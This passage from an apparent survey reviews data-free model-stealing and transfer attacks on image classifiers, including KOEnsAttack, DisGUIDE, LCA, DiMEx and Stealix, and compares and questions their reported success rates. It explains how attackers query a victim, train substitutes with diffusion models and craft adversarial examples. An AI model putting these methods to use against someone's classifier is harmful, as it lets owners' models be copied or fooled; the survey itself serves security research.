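$$L_S=\sum_{j}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(S_1(x_j),V(x_j)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(S_2(x_j),V(x_j)\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_{j}\Big|\cos\big(M(S_1(x_j)),M(S_2(x_j))\big)\Big|,$$

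where *M* removes the logit for the victim's class. The last term is zero when the two remaining lists of logits are perpendicular.

Suppose the victim classifies an image as "cat" and the other classes are dog, frog and truck. If one substitute's logits for those three classes are (2, −1, 0) and the other's are (1, 2, 0), the two vectors are perpendicular. Both substitutes can still predict "cat", but their second-ranked classes are dog and frog respectively. If both gave (2, −1, 0), the penalty would be at its maximum.

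Yang and colleagues reason that an adversarial example that fools two different networks, each with boundaries similar to the victim's, will probably fool the victim too. A linear example supports this. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the directions, each of length 1, in which an image must move to fool each substitute, and *v* the direction that fools the victim. Suppose both *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> have a cosine of 0.5 with *v*. If they are identical, combining them changes nothing. If they are perpendicular, the combined direction has a cosine of

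$$v\cdot\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}=\frac{0.5+0.5}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

with *v*. The parts of the two directions that have nothing to do with the victim partly cancel out, while the useful parts add up. KOEnsAttack combines the gradients of both substitutes when it crafts adversarial examples, so it could benefit in this way. Its loss acts on logits, though, and perpendicular logits do not guarantee perpendicular gradients.

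KOEnsAttack's loss also gives up some accuracy in principle to make its two substitutes differ. If both copied the victim perfectly, their logits would be identical and the penalty would be as large as possible. Hard labels also don't show whether dog or frog is the better second choice for an image, so the loss makes the substitutes differ without showing which is right. Yang and colleagues describe this as learning complementary knowledge from the victim, but some of the difference may be arbitrary. They report no substitute accuracies, so the effect on the quality of the copy is unknown.

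### KOEnsAttack compared with DisGUIDE

Yang and colleagues trained every attack in their comparison with the same pair of substitutes. KOEnsAttack and DisGUIDE both received hard labels. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 victim, KOEnsAttack had 3 million queries and DisGUIDE had 8 million. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the budgets were 4 million and 10 million. The budgets were presumably the same for the other victims on each data set. ViT is a vision transformer, an image classifier whose design is very different from a convolutional network's. With PGD, the success rates were:

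| Victim | Targeted, KOEnsAttack | Targeted, DisGUIDE | Untargeted, KOEnsAttack | Untargeted, DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 97.82% | 95.32% | 99.78% | 99.60% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 95.44% | 69.46% | 99.89% | 95.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 51.79% | 31.56% | 82.60% | 61.23% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 60.48% | 57.20% | 97.85% | 95.98% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 42.87% | 29.02% | 96.73% | 92.35% |
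| CIFAR-100, ViT | 32.35% | 18.34% | 85.43% | 74.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.22% | 1.03% | 78.23% | 39.35% |

The two attacks perform almost equally on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 victim, where KOEnsAttack's main advantage is that it needs 62.5% fewer queries. Its untargeted lead of 0.18 points there means very little because both attacks nearly always succeed. Its targeted leads of 14 to 26 points on the VGG-19 and ViT victims are more informative. In most cases, the vision transformers were harder to fool than the convolutional victims on the same data set, perhaps because both substitutes are convolutional.

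Yang and colleagues highlight an untargeted success rate of 98.12% on CIFAR-100, using BIM against the ResNet-34 victim, which is 1.02 points above DisGUIDE with 6 million fewer queries. The corresponding targeted rates were 69.79% and 68.24%.

The saving in queries may be smaller than the difference in budgets suggests, because DisGUIDE could have come close to its final success rate on the ResNet-34 victim long before it had used 8 million queries. For the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 victim, Yang and colleagues also plot targeted success rates at equal budgets of up to 3 million queries, and again find KOEnsAttack more efficient.

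KOEnsAttack also outperformed all the older attacks rerun for the comparison, including DFTA, IDEAL, DFMS and DFME. Its closest competitor on the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 victim was STDatav2, which uses proxy images and reached 95.13% in the targeted attack, 0.31 points behind. The comparison does not include QEDG, MetaDFME or Wei and colleagues' attack.

The paper states no perturbation bound for the adversarial examples. Because a larger bound makes every attack succeed more often, readers can use these figures to rank the attacks that Yang and colleagues ran, but not to compare KOEnsAttack with results from other papers.

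### How much the gradient steps add, and what they cost

To separate the two parts of KOEnsAttack, Yang and colleagues started from a baseline with only the class-diversity loss and the cross-entropy loss. They then added orthogonalisation, the gradient steps, or both. Each cell gives the targeted and then the untargeted success rate:

| | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
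|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.00%, 83.63% | 29.82%, 87.06% | 0.66%, 40.04% |
| With orthogonalisation | 55.44%, 89.37% | 36.60%, 89.40% | 1.31%, 47.65% |
| With gradient steps | 93.74%, 99.85% | 58.31%, 97.06% | 8.19%, 64.54% |
| With both | 95.44%, 99.89% | 60.48%, 97.85% | 15.22%, 78.23% |

The gradient steps account for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, they raised the targeted success rate from 49.00% to 93.74%, and orthogonalisation then added less than 2 points. Orthogonalisation mattered more on Tiny ImageNet, where it added a further 7 points to the targeted rate and almost 14 to the untargeted rate.

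The baseline has no disagreement loss, so the 45-point jump does not measure how much better gradient steps are than a generator trained on disagreement. For a rough comparison, DisGUIDE reached 69.46% on the same CIFAR-10 victim, about midway between the baseline and the version with gradient steps. On CIFAR-100, with 2.5 times as many queries, DisGUIDE reached 57.20%, only about one point below the version with gradient steps. DisGUIDE differs from that version in other ways too, but the results suggest that gradient steps find better images than a disagreement loss does on CIFAR-10, and mainly save queries on CIFAR-100.

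The method takes more computing time because the attacker has to run every image forwards and backwards through both substitutes in each step. Yang and colleagues tested one to five steps on the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 victim and found that the success rate rose steadily with the number of steps. Their plot covers success rates from 91% to 97% and training times from 9 to 16 hours, so going from one step to five added at most about seven hours of training on an Nvidia RTX 3090. An attacker who pays for each query would probably accept that in exchange for 5 million fewer queries. The additional computation is harder to justify if the victim model runs on the attacker's own device and queries are free.

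## Pretrained diffusion models in place of a trained generator

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker trains a generator from random weights during the attack. Since 2023, several attacks have instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that someone else has already trained on a large collection of real images, so the attacker doesn't have to train it.

### What an untrained generator wastes

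A generator with random weights outputs noise. Since CIFAR-10 classifiers put most noise into the same class, the attacker learns little from the victim's answers. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this the "cold start" problem and say that attacks with an untrained generator waste thousands of queries on it. They add that sending a burst of noise at the start also makes an attack easier to detect.

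The early images are so poor because the generators have had few updates. DFME updates its generator once every 1,792 queries, so it completes only two updates in its first 5,000 queries, while DisGUIDE completes 19. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks with 5,000 queries and found that the images still looked almost like random noise and the substitute models were little more accurate than random guessing.

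A few thousand wasted queries hardly matter in a budget of 20 million, but they can use up a budget of 5,000. After the noise phase, the generator still has to learn what the victim's images look like, which is probably why 100 real images saved MAZE-PD so many queries.

A diffusion model has learned what images look like before the attack starts. In training, a network sees real images with noise added and learns to predict the noise, by minimising

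$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta,t}\,\lVert \eta-\eta_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2,$$

where η is the noise, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the image after *t* steps of adding it, and η<sub>θ</sub> is the network's prediction. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

The attacks below use Stable Diffusion, a public model that works on a compressed version of the image called a latent code. The code has 16,384 numbers, while the finished 512-by-512-pixel image has 786,432 colour values. The user can steer the result with a text prompt or with the latent code of an existing image. With the prompt "a photo of a cat", even the first image should show a cat, and generating it requires no queries to the victim.

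Hondru and Ionescu (2023) describe an early attack of this kind in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*. They generate images with a pretrained diffusion model, using a simple prompt containing each class name, and send the victim only as many as the query budget allows. The substitute then labels the remaining images by comparing them with the ones the victim has labelled, and trains on both groups. They report that the attack generally beat four earlier ones on CIFAR-10, photographs of food and facial expressions.

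### LCA: varying the images that the victim recognises

Images generated from prompts alone match the victim's training data poorly. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-100 class names as prompts for Stable Diffusion, which produced drawings, landscapes, close-ups and pictures of text. For some classes, the victim assigned fewer than 10% of the images to the intended class.

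The LCA (latent code augmentation) attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker generates images from class-name prompts and sends the victim each image twice, once clean and once with a little added noise. If the noise barely changes the victim's probabilities, or leaves a hard label unchanged, the attacker keeps the image's latent code, collecting ten codes per class by default.

Shao and colleagues call this step membership inference, after attacks that work out whether an image was in a model's training set. Classifiers tend to give more stable answers for their training images. But every image here is synthetic, so the test can only find images that the victim classifies stably, and these may not resemble its training data. As printed, the test also doesn't check that the victim's class matches the prompt.

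In the second stage, the attacker alters the stored codes by shifting, rotating, cropping or adding noise to them, or by blending two codes from the same class. Each altered code then guides Stable Diffusion together with the class-name prompt. Altering the code works better than altering the picture. Shifting a picture leaves a blank strip at the edge, which Stable Diffusion copies into the new image, but the model fills the gap left by shifting a code with plausible content.

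The first stage is cheap. For CIFAR-10 it took 389 queries with soft labels and 269 with hard labels, out of a total budget of 500,000. The substitute was a modified ResNet-34. Its success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Victim | Labels | Crafting method | Untargeted ASR | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | soft | PGD | 82.54% | 35.19% |
| ResNet-34 | soft | PGD | 89.64% | 39.15% |
| ResNet-18 | soft | PGD | 90.29% | 48.36% |
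| ResNet-18 | soft | BIM | 93.33% | 74.79% |
| ResNet-18 | hard | BIM | 90.65% | 70.09% |

Switching to hard labels lowered attack success by less than 3 points in the untargeted attack and less than 5 in the targeted one. As with DFTA, the type of label hardly affects how the attacker makes the images. Shao and colleagues report no substitute accuracies, so these results don't show how good a copy LCA produces.

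With the ResNet-18 victim and BIM, LCA passed 90% attack success after about 200,000 queries. At larger budgets it beat a substitute trained on the victim's own training images. Shao and colleagues suggest that those 50,000 images are too few to train a substitute well, whereas LCA keeps generating new ones.

On CIFAR-100, with a million queries, LCA's untargeted success rate against a ResNet-50 was 97.82% with PGD, higher than any of its CIFAR-10 results. But the average perturbation distance was also larger, at 4.32 compared with about 1 on CIFAR-10, so the higher rate does not mean the attack works better with more classes. If the distance is Euclidean, as assumed for DaST, a typical pixel changed by about 20/255 on CIFAR-100 and by 4/255 or 5/255 on CIFAR-10.

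The CIFAR-100 ablation holds the perturbation constant, so it is more informative. It uses BIM and the same ResNet-50 victim, and each cell gives the untargeted and then the targeted rate:

| Images used to train the substitute | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Class-name prompts only | 60.85%, 21.47% | 61.88%, 15.48% |
| Images that passed the stability test | 65.51%, 25.24% | 66.34%, 18.78% |
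| Full LCA | 97.59%, 50.46% | 97.98%, 47.46% |

Most of the gain comes from varying the codes. The run in the middle row may have had fewer different images than the full attack, so some of that gain may come from the full attack's larger number of images. Either way, a pretrained model with plain prompts does far worse than the full attack.

### Shi and colleagues: training before the first query

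Shi and colleagues use plain prompts but get more out of them. The attacker generates 200,000 images per data set with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, then shrinks them to the victim's image size. For CIFAR-10, that is four times as many images as the real training set. The attack then has two steps:

1. The attacker trains the substitute on the synthetic images, using the class name in the prompt as the label. This takes no queries.
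2. The attacker sends the victim a small random subset, with equal numbers from each class, and fine-tunes the substitute on the answers.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 substitute. The victims are ResNet-34s, and ImageSquawk is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data set | Victim | Without queries | Query budget | With hard labels | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 80.6% | 5,000 | 81.51% | 88.8% |
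| CIFAR-100 | 79.89% | 45.5% | 150,000 | 60.51% | 72.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.55% | – | 200,000 | 45.97% | 58.5% |
| ImageSquawk | 92.47% | – | 30 | 73.64% | 83.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the 5,000 hard labels added less than one point to the accuracy the substitute had already reached by training on synthetic images. (Elsewhere in the paper, Shi and colleagues give 87% for the same budget, but they also report 84.22% for 10,000 queries, which fits the lower figure better.) Without the first training step, accuracy was only 47.9%. The attacker therefore learned very little from the victim, and the result mainly shows that Stable Diffusion can supply a training set for ten common classes. On CIFAR-100, the victim's hard labels helped more, adding 15 points.

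Soft labels seem to help a great deal, but the ImageSquawk row is a reason to doubt this. The only stated difference between the two runs is whether the victim returned probabilities or just the top class for 30 images, and it is hard to see how 30 lists of probabilities could raise accuracy by 10 points.

The abstract reports a query budget one-hundredth the size of earlier attacks' together with a 98.68% attack success rate, but the two come from different experiments. The 98.68% is for untargeted BIM on CIFAR-10 with soft labels, a perturbation bound of 8/255 and 150,000 queries, which is 30 times the budget used for the accuracy result. With hard labels and the same budget, the rate was 70.79%. Shi and colleagues do not name the victim model for these tests, but it was presumably the ResNet-34 from their other experiments.

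The 98.68% itself is also doubtful, because every CIFAR-100 success rate in the soft-label table is exactly 1.00 point higher than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. This holds for both the attack and the DFME rerun, across three crafting methods, each with and without a target. Separate experiments would almost never produce that pattern, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

Shi and colleagues also found that during the first training step, the substitute's accuracy kept rising, but its attack success rate peaked within about five epochs and then fell. They advise stopping early if the attacker mainly wants to fool the victim. This fits the argument in *Delving into Data* that a more accurate substitute can be worse at fooling the victim.

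### DiMEx: searching for images that confuse the victim

LCA and the attack by Shi and colleagues use the victim's answers very little when choosing images, while DiMEx uses them throughout. DiMEx searches Stable Diffusion's latent codes for images the victim is unsure about, because these should lie near the victim's decision boundaries. Black-Box Ripper, an older attack that Hondru and Ionescu describe, also searched a pretrained generator's images, using an evolutionary algorithm. However, it looked for images that the victim classified confidently, and it set no limit on queries.

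A search over 16,384 numbers would take far too many queries, so DiMEx searches a much smaller space. The attacker draws a random matrix *A* once, which turns a short list of numbers *u* into a full latent code *Au*. The aim is to find

$$\max_{u}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{K}V_i(x)\log V_i(x),\qquad x=G(Au),$$

where *G* is the frozen diffusion model. The expression is the entropy of the victim's answer, which is highest when the victim is least certain.

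The attacker cannot compute how the entropy changes with *u*, so DiMEx uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. From the points tried so far, a statistical model (a Gaussian process) predicts the entropy at every other point, along with how uncertain each prediction is. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a promising *u*, weighing a high predicted entropy against the value of exploring an uncertain region.
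2. The attacker adds small random changes to the code *Au*, turns the resulting cloud of codes into images, and sends these to the victim.
3. The attacker stores the images and answers for training the substitute, and updates the statistical model with the entropy measured at *Au*.

The set of nearby images is meant to show the substitute model how the victim's outputs change around a decision boundary, which a single image cannot do.

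This objective needs soft labels. If the victim returns only its top class, every output has zero entropy and the search has no signal to optimize. Thesia and Suthar nevertheless describe hard labels as their standard setting and report results for both label types, without saying what replaces the entropy. With hard labels, DiMEx may amount to random sampling from the diffusion model.

The victims were ResNet-34s that had been through ImageNet training before learning their own task, and the substitutes were ResNet-18s. The table gives agreement with the victim, first for hard labels and then for soft labels:

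| Data set | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5%, 58.3% | 68.9%, 79.4% | 83.1%, 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 25.1%, 33.5% | 62.3%, 70.4% | 85.2%, 87.8% |
| SVHN | DiMEx | 52.1%, 65.4% | 81.5%, 88.1% | 92.4%, 95.1% |
| SVHN | DFME | 35.6%, 42.8% | 75.2%, 81.5% | 94.1%, 95.8% |
| GTSRB | DiMEx | 55.4%, 72.1% | 86.3%, 91.2% | 96.1%, 97.8% |
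| GTSRB | DFME | 38.2%, 46.7% | 82.1%, 88.4% | 97.2%, 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiMEx | 20.0%, 28.4% | 45.0%, 53.6% | 59.4%, 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 5.0%, 9.2% | 18.0%, 24.5% | 40.0%, 46.8% |

DiMEx leads by a wide margin at 2,000 queries. With hard labels, DFME has overtaken it by 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB, as expected if a pretrained model mainly saves early queries. On CIFAR-100, DiMEx is still almost 20 points ahead.

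The DFME figures are far too high for the attack as Truong and colleagues described it. That attack would have updated its generator only once in 2,000 queries, and it needed millions of queries to make a good copy on CIFAR-10. Substitutes that started from ImageNet weights could explain the high figures, but Thesia and Suthar mention such weights only for the victims. If their substitutes also started from these weights, DiMEx's scores would have been higher as well.

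Thesia and Suthar give no substitute accuracies. They report an "attack success rate" of 84.9% on CIFAR-10 in a test of defences, but they don't define the term or describe any adversarial examples, so the figure should not be compared with the success rates of other attacks. It may measure how well the attack copied the victim, though it matches none of DiMEx's agreement scores.

### Does a pretrained model count as data?

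All of these papers say that their attacks need none of the victim's training data. One could object that the attacker still benefits from real images, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a subset of LAION, a very large collection of captioned pictures. Sanyal and colleagues described the borrowed photographs in DFMS-HL as a "weak image prior", meaning outside knowledge of what images look like. Stable Diffusion provides a much stronger prior, because it has learned to match words with images of objects such as cats, trucks and ships.

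Shao and colleagues reply that LCA remains data-free because nobody trained or fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the victim's data. But CIFAR-10's classes are everyday animals and vehicles, so Stable Diffusion has certainly learned from other pictures of them. The paper also reports no check for copies of the victim's training images in LAION.

The prompts add a second kind of outside knowledge, the names of the victim's classes. LCA and the attack by Shi and colleagues both need these names, whereas DFME needs only the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the substitute trained without any queries is 80.6% accurate and the victim about 94%, so the two must agree on at least 74% of the test images. DiMEx, whose published algorithm contains no prompts, reached only 68.9% agreement after 10,000 hard-label queries. The set-ups differ, but the ten class names seem to have helped more than the 10,000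 queries did.

In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to the prompts for a more practical reason. A class name may be too vague to describe the victim's images, and an attacker may not know the field well enough to write a better prompt. They argue that high-value classifiers are most common in specialised fields, where this problem is worst. Research that assumes good prompts could therefore misjudge the threat.

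The main argument for these attacks is that the models are public. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion or pay for a similar service, so a classifier owner who assumes that attackers will start from random noise is underestimating them. Zhuang and colleagues make the same point and conclude that open image generators may make copying attacks more dangerous than researchers had recognised.

This reply is convincing as an argument about risk, but it doesn't make the query counts comparable. DFME has to learn what a useful image looks like from its 20 million queries, while the other attacks get that knowledge from a pretrained model. A fair test of the attack method would give every attack the same pretrained model, or at least compare each one with a substitute trained on images generated from prompts, without any queries. Of the three attacks, only the one by Shi and colleagues is reported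 with that zero-query figure.

### Classes the diffusion model covers poorly

The argument that attackers already have these models also depends on the models being able to generate images of the victim's classes. They are least likely to be able to do this when such images are hard to collect, since those images are probably rare in the models' training data too.

None of the three attacks was tested this way. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subsets contain mostly familiar objects. Thesia and Suthar mention medical and industrial images as cases where an attacker cannot find suitable photographs, but they tested neither. SVHN and GTSRB are narrower than CIFAR-10, but house numbers and road signs appear in many street photographs. DiMEx's agreement after 2,000 queries was higher on both than on CIFAR-10. It is unclear how a search without prompts would find house numbers, although the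 paper's illustration shows digit-like images from the first round.

The closest test is on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land use. Its class names, such as "AnnualCrop", "PermanentCrop", "Highway" and "SeaLake", make poor prompts. "A photo of a highway" would probably produce a road seen from the ground, and "PermanentCrop" doesn't specify an orchard seen from above. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, hand-written prompts and CIFAR-10 photographs both worked poorly on this victim.

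The Stealix attack works out its prompts from the victim's hard labels. The attacker needs one real image of each class. A second public model, which links pictures to text, finds a prompt that fits this image, and Stable Diffusion makes new images from the prompt. The attacker sends these images to the victim, scores each prompt by how often the victim returns the intended class, and uses both the accepted and rejected images to improve the next prompts. For instance, if pictures of bottles beside a pool keep getting the wrong label, the attack steers the next prompt away from pools. A genetic algorithm, which selects and recombines the best candidates, keeps several prompts per class so that the images stay varied.

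With small query budgets, Stealix improved the substitute's accuracy by up to 22.2% over methods that used class names or hand-written prompts. This suggests that Stable Diffusion could already generate usable satellite images but needed better prompts. However, the attacker also had ten real satellite images, one per class, which the original data-free setting rules out. The result also does not show how well the attack would work on images that are very rare in the diffusion model's training data, such as scans from an unusual medical instrument. No prompt could make up for that, and an attacker might then do better with a generator trained from scratch.

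## How the same attack scores in different papers

Most of these attacks have more than one published score on CIFAR-10, because researchers who propose a new attack usually rerun older ones for comparison. The scores for a single attack can differ by almost 80 points. *Attackers Can Do Better* groups results by query budget, type of data and type of label before comparing them. The tables below list most of these conditions, along with the networks.

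The first table gives substitute accuracy. "Own" marks the paper that introduced the attack.

| Attack | Run by | Victim | Substitute | Labels | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Kariyappa and colleagues (own) | ResNet-20 | 22-layer WideResNet | soft | 30 million | 89.85% |
| MAZE | Truong and colleagues | ResNet-34-8x | ResNet-18-8x | soft | 20 million | 45.6% |
| MAZE | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | soft | 5,000 | 10.7% |
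| DFME | Truong and colleagues (own) | ResNet-34-8x | ResNet-18-8x | soft | 20 million | 88.1% |
| DFME | Dual Students' paper | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 20 million | 68.40% |
| DFME | Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 4 million | 43.9% |
| DFME | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | soft | 5,000 | 10.8% |
| DFMS-HL | Sanyal and colleagues (own) | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 8 million | 84.51% |
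| DFMS-HL | Dual Students' paper | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 20 million | 79.61% |
| DFMS-HL | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 5,000 | 11.17% |
| IDEAL | Zhang, Chen and Lyu (own) | ResNet-34 | ResNet | hard | 250,000 | 68.82% |
| IDEAL | *CaBaGe* | ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | hard | 250,000 | 20.40% |
| DisGUIDE | Rosenthal and colleagues (own) | ResNet-34 | two ResNet-18s | hard | 8 million | 87.93% |
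| DisGUIDE | *CaBaGe* | ResNet-34 | two ResNet-34s | hard | 250,000 | 18.05% |
| DisGUIDE | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 5,000 | 12.57% |

The second table gives untargeted attack success rates with PGD. Only DaST and DFTA have a figure from their own papers, because the papers that introduced DFME, DFMS-HL, IDEAL and DisGUIDE measured only accuracy.

| Attack | Run by | Victim | Substitute | Labels | Queries | Perturbation bound | ASR |
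|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | Zhou and colleagues (own) | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | hard | no limit | average distance 1.1 | 17.80% |
| DaST | Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 250,000 | 8/255 | 26.99% |
| DaST | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 (presumably) | ResNet-18 | hard | 150,000 | 8/255 | 8.05% |
| DFTA | Zhang and colleagues (own) | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 250,000 | 8/255 | 99.41% |
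| DFTA | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 (presumably) | ResNet-18 | hard | 150,000 | 8/255 | 49.44% |
| DFTA | Yang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | VGG-13 and Inception-v3 | hard | 8 million | none stated | 52.90% |
| DFME | Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 250,000 | 8/255 | 40.51% |
| DFME | Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 (presumably) | ResNet-18 | hard | 150,000 | 8/255 | 17.75% |
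| DFME | Dual Students' paper | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | soft | 20 million | 3/255 | 83.59% |
| DFME | Yang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | VGG-13 and Inception-v3 | soft | 8 million | none stated | 97.14% |
| DFMS-HL | Dual Students' paper | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | hard | 20 million | 3/255 | 72.40% |
| DFMS-HL | Yang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | VGG-13 and Inception-v3 | hard | 8 million | none stated | 78.12% |
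| IDEAL | Yang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | VGG-13 and Inception-v3 | hard | 8 million | none stated | 64.12% |
| DisGUIDE | Yang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | VGG-13 and Inception-v3 | hard | 8 million | none stated | 99.60% |

### MAZE at 89.85%, 45.6% and 10.7%

The 45.6% comes from Truong and colleagues, who asked for MAZE's code, did not get it, and wrote their own version from the paper. They also used different networks and two-thirds of MAZE's original query budget. Nobody has measured how much each difference affected the score.

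The smaller query budget probably explains at most a small part of the gap. DFME scored less than 2 points lower with 20 million queries than with 30 million. MAZE may be more sensitive to its budget, but a fall from 89.85% to 45.6% seems too large for the budget alone to explain.

The rewritten version worked on SVHN, where it reached 91.1% with 2 million queries, compared with 93.85% with 5 million in MAZE's own paper. SVHN is an easy test, since random inputs alone gave over 84%, but the attack clearly learned something more. A setting that matters little on SVHN but a lot on CIFAR-10 would explain both results. Truong and colleagues say their early experiments suggest that accuracy can be sensitive to such settings, so tuning is a plausible cause. Checking this would require MAZE's original code.

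Kariyappa and colleagues claim that MAZE's copies reach 0.91 to 0.99 times the victim's accuracy. In the rerun, the ratio was 0.95 on SVHN but 0.48 on CIFAR-10.

The 10.7% is much easier to explain, because Shi and colleagues report it in their appendix for a budget of 5,000 queries, one six-thousandth of what MAZE used originally. MAZE takes 2,048 queries per round, so it would complete only two rounds. DFMS-HL normally sends 50,000 queries before it starts adjusting its generator to balance the classes. On ImageSquawk, Shi and colleagues allowed every attack 30 queries, less than a quarter of one MAZE batch. All the older attacks in these ten-class tests scored between 10% and 14%, while guessing gives 10%. The scores show that these attacks need far more than 5,000 queries, but not which of them is best.

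Reruns with a few hundred thousand queries are harder to reconcile. In Zhang, Chen and Lyu's test, DFME reached 51.28% accuracy with 250,000 soft-label queries. In Thesia and Suthar's test, it agreed with the victim on 87.8% of images after 100,000. When Shi and colleagues gave the older attacks 500,000 queries, the best of them finished 32.3 points behind their own attack, which puts that older attack at about 49%. Thesia and Suthar's figure is the outlier, perhaps because their substitutes started from ImageNet weights.

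### DFTA and DFME change places

The largest reversal between papers is in the ranking of DFTA and DFME. With PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates of 99.41% for DFTA and 40.51% for DFME, while Yang and colleagues report 52.90% for DFTA and 97.14% for DFME.

DFME's score rose because Yang and colleagues gave it 32 times as many queries. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment also shows the effect of a larger budget, as their version of DFME reached 97.8% with 4 million hard-label queries and BIM. Yang and colleagues also gave DFME soft labels, while the other attacks in their test received only hard labels.

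Zhang and colleagues had to adapt DFME to hard labels themselves, using DaST's framework. This adaptation does not seem to explain DFME's low score in their paper, because at 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, PGD success rates were almost the same with hard labels (40.51%) as with soft labels (40.69%). The adaptation seems to matter more when the number of queries is large. On MNIST with BIM, going from 20,000 to 10 million queries raised DFME's success rate from 70.18% to 90.36% with soft labels, but only from 68.89% to 70.85% with hard labels.

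DFME's hard-label scores therefore depend on who adapted it. The version in the Dual Students paper produced a copy with 68.40% accuracy, compared with 43.9% for Zhang and colleagues' version, but it had five times as many queries. Other researchers' soft-label results for DFME are more consistent. On CIFAR-100, DFME scored 26.46% in the Dual Students paper. Nguyen and colleagues report that MetaDFME's accuracy of 56.42% was 2.32 times DFME's, which puts DFME at about 24%.

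### Why did DFTA's success rate halve?

DFTA's lower score is much harder to explain than DFME's higher one. Shi and colleagues, who call the attack TEBA, closely matched the original setup. They used the same perturbation bound and step size, a ResNet-18 substitute, and presumably a ResNet-34 victim, and they say they followed Zhang and colleagues' training settings. They got 55.43% with a budget of 150,000 queries, which should have been enough, because Zhang and colleagues report 98.0% with BIM after 60,000.

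Part of the gap may come from the test rather than DFTA. The table compares the two papers' hard-label BIM results on CIFAR-10. JPBA is an older attack that starts from real images.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues, 250,000 queries | Shi and colleagues, 150,000 queries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPBA | 33.23% | 10.76% | 22.5 points |
| KnockoffNets | 31.86% | 9.47% | 22.4 points |
| DaST | 34.43% | 11.94% | 22.5 points |
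| DFME | 42.07% | 19.54% | 22.5 points |
| DFTA | 99.22% | 55.43% | 43.8 points |

A smaller budget would be unlikely to lower the scores of four such different attacks equally. The victim may have been harder to fool, or the two research groups may have chosen or counted the test images differently. If so, the same cause may explain about half of DFTA's drop. But the differences are oddly even, like the constant one-point offset in Shi and colleagues' soft-label results. With FGSM and PGD, the same four attacks' scores dropped by 19 to 25 points.

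Differences in how queries are counted could explain some of the remaining gap. Zhang and colleagues count 256 queries per epoch, but their pseudocode would use at least 2,560. A strict limit of 150,000 queries would therefore allow at most 58 epochs of DFTA, not the 400 that Zhang and colleagues specify. Shi and colleagues don't say how they counted queries.

This cannot explain the result of the rerun by Yang and colleagues, because its 8 million queries would cover more than 1,500 epochs even at two queries per image. The unreported perturbation bound cannot explain it either, because a tight bound would also have hurt DFME, which scored 97.14% in the same test.

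Two causes remain plausible. Yang and colleagues replaced DFTA's single ResNet-18 with a VGG-13 and an Inception-v3, and DFTA may perform badly with that pair. They may also have trained DFTA with unsuitable settings. Their substitutes' learning rate started at 0.1, ten times the value in DFTA's paper, and their generator's learning rate was a tenth of DFTA's. They don't say whether they kept the original settings for the older attacks.

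The Tiny ImageNet results suggest that at least one of their DFTA runs failed outright. The untargeted success rate was exactly 0% with FGSM and BIM, but 8.479% with PGD. One would expect this from a substitute that gives the same output for every image. Its gradient would be zero, so FGSM and BIM would leave the images unchanged. But PGD usually starts from a random point within the bound, and that noise alone would fool the victim on some images.

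IDEAL, which has nearly the same generator as DFTA, also did badly in this test. It scored 64.12% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34. On SVHN, IDEAL reached 33.83% and DFTA 41.60%, while every other attack reached at least 89%. A weakness in their similar generators would be consistent with these results. Pei and colleagues criticize both generators for making images that the substitute already classifies with confidence. That would also explain why millions of queries helped so little.

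Two groups with very different set-ups both found that DFTA fools a CIFAR-10 victim only about half the time. Until someone reproduces the original success rate of 98% to 99%, it is weak evidence that 250,000 hard-label queries are enough.

### DaST's scattered success rates

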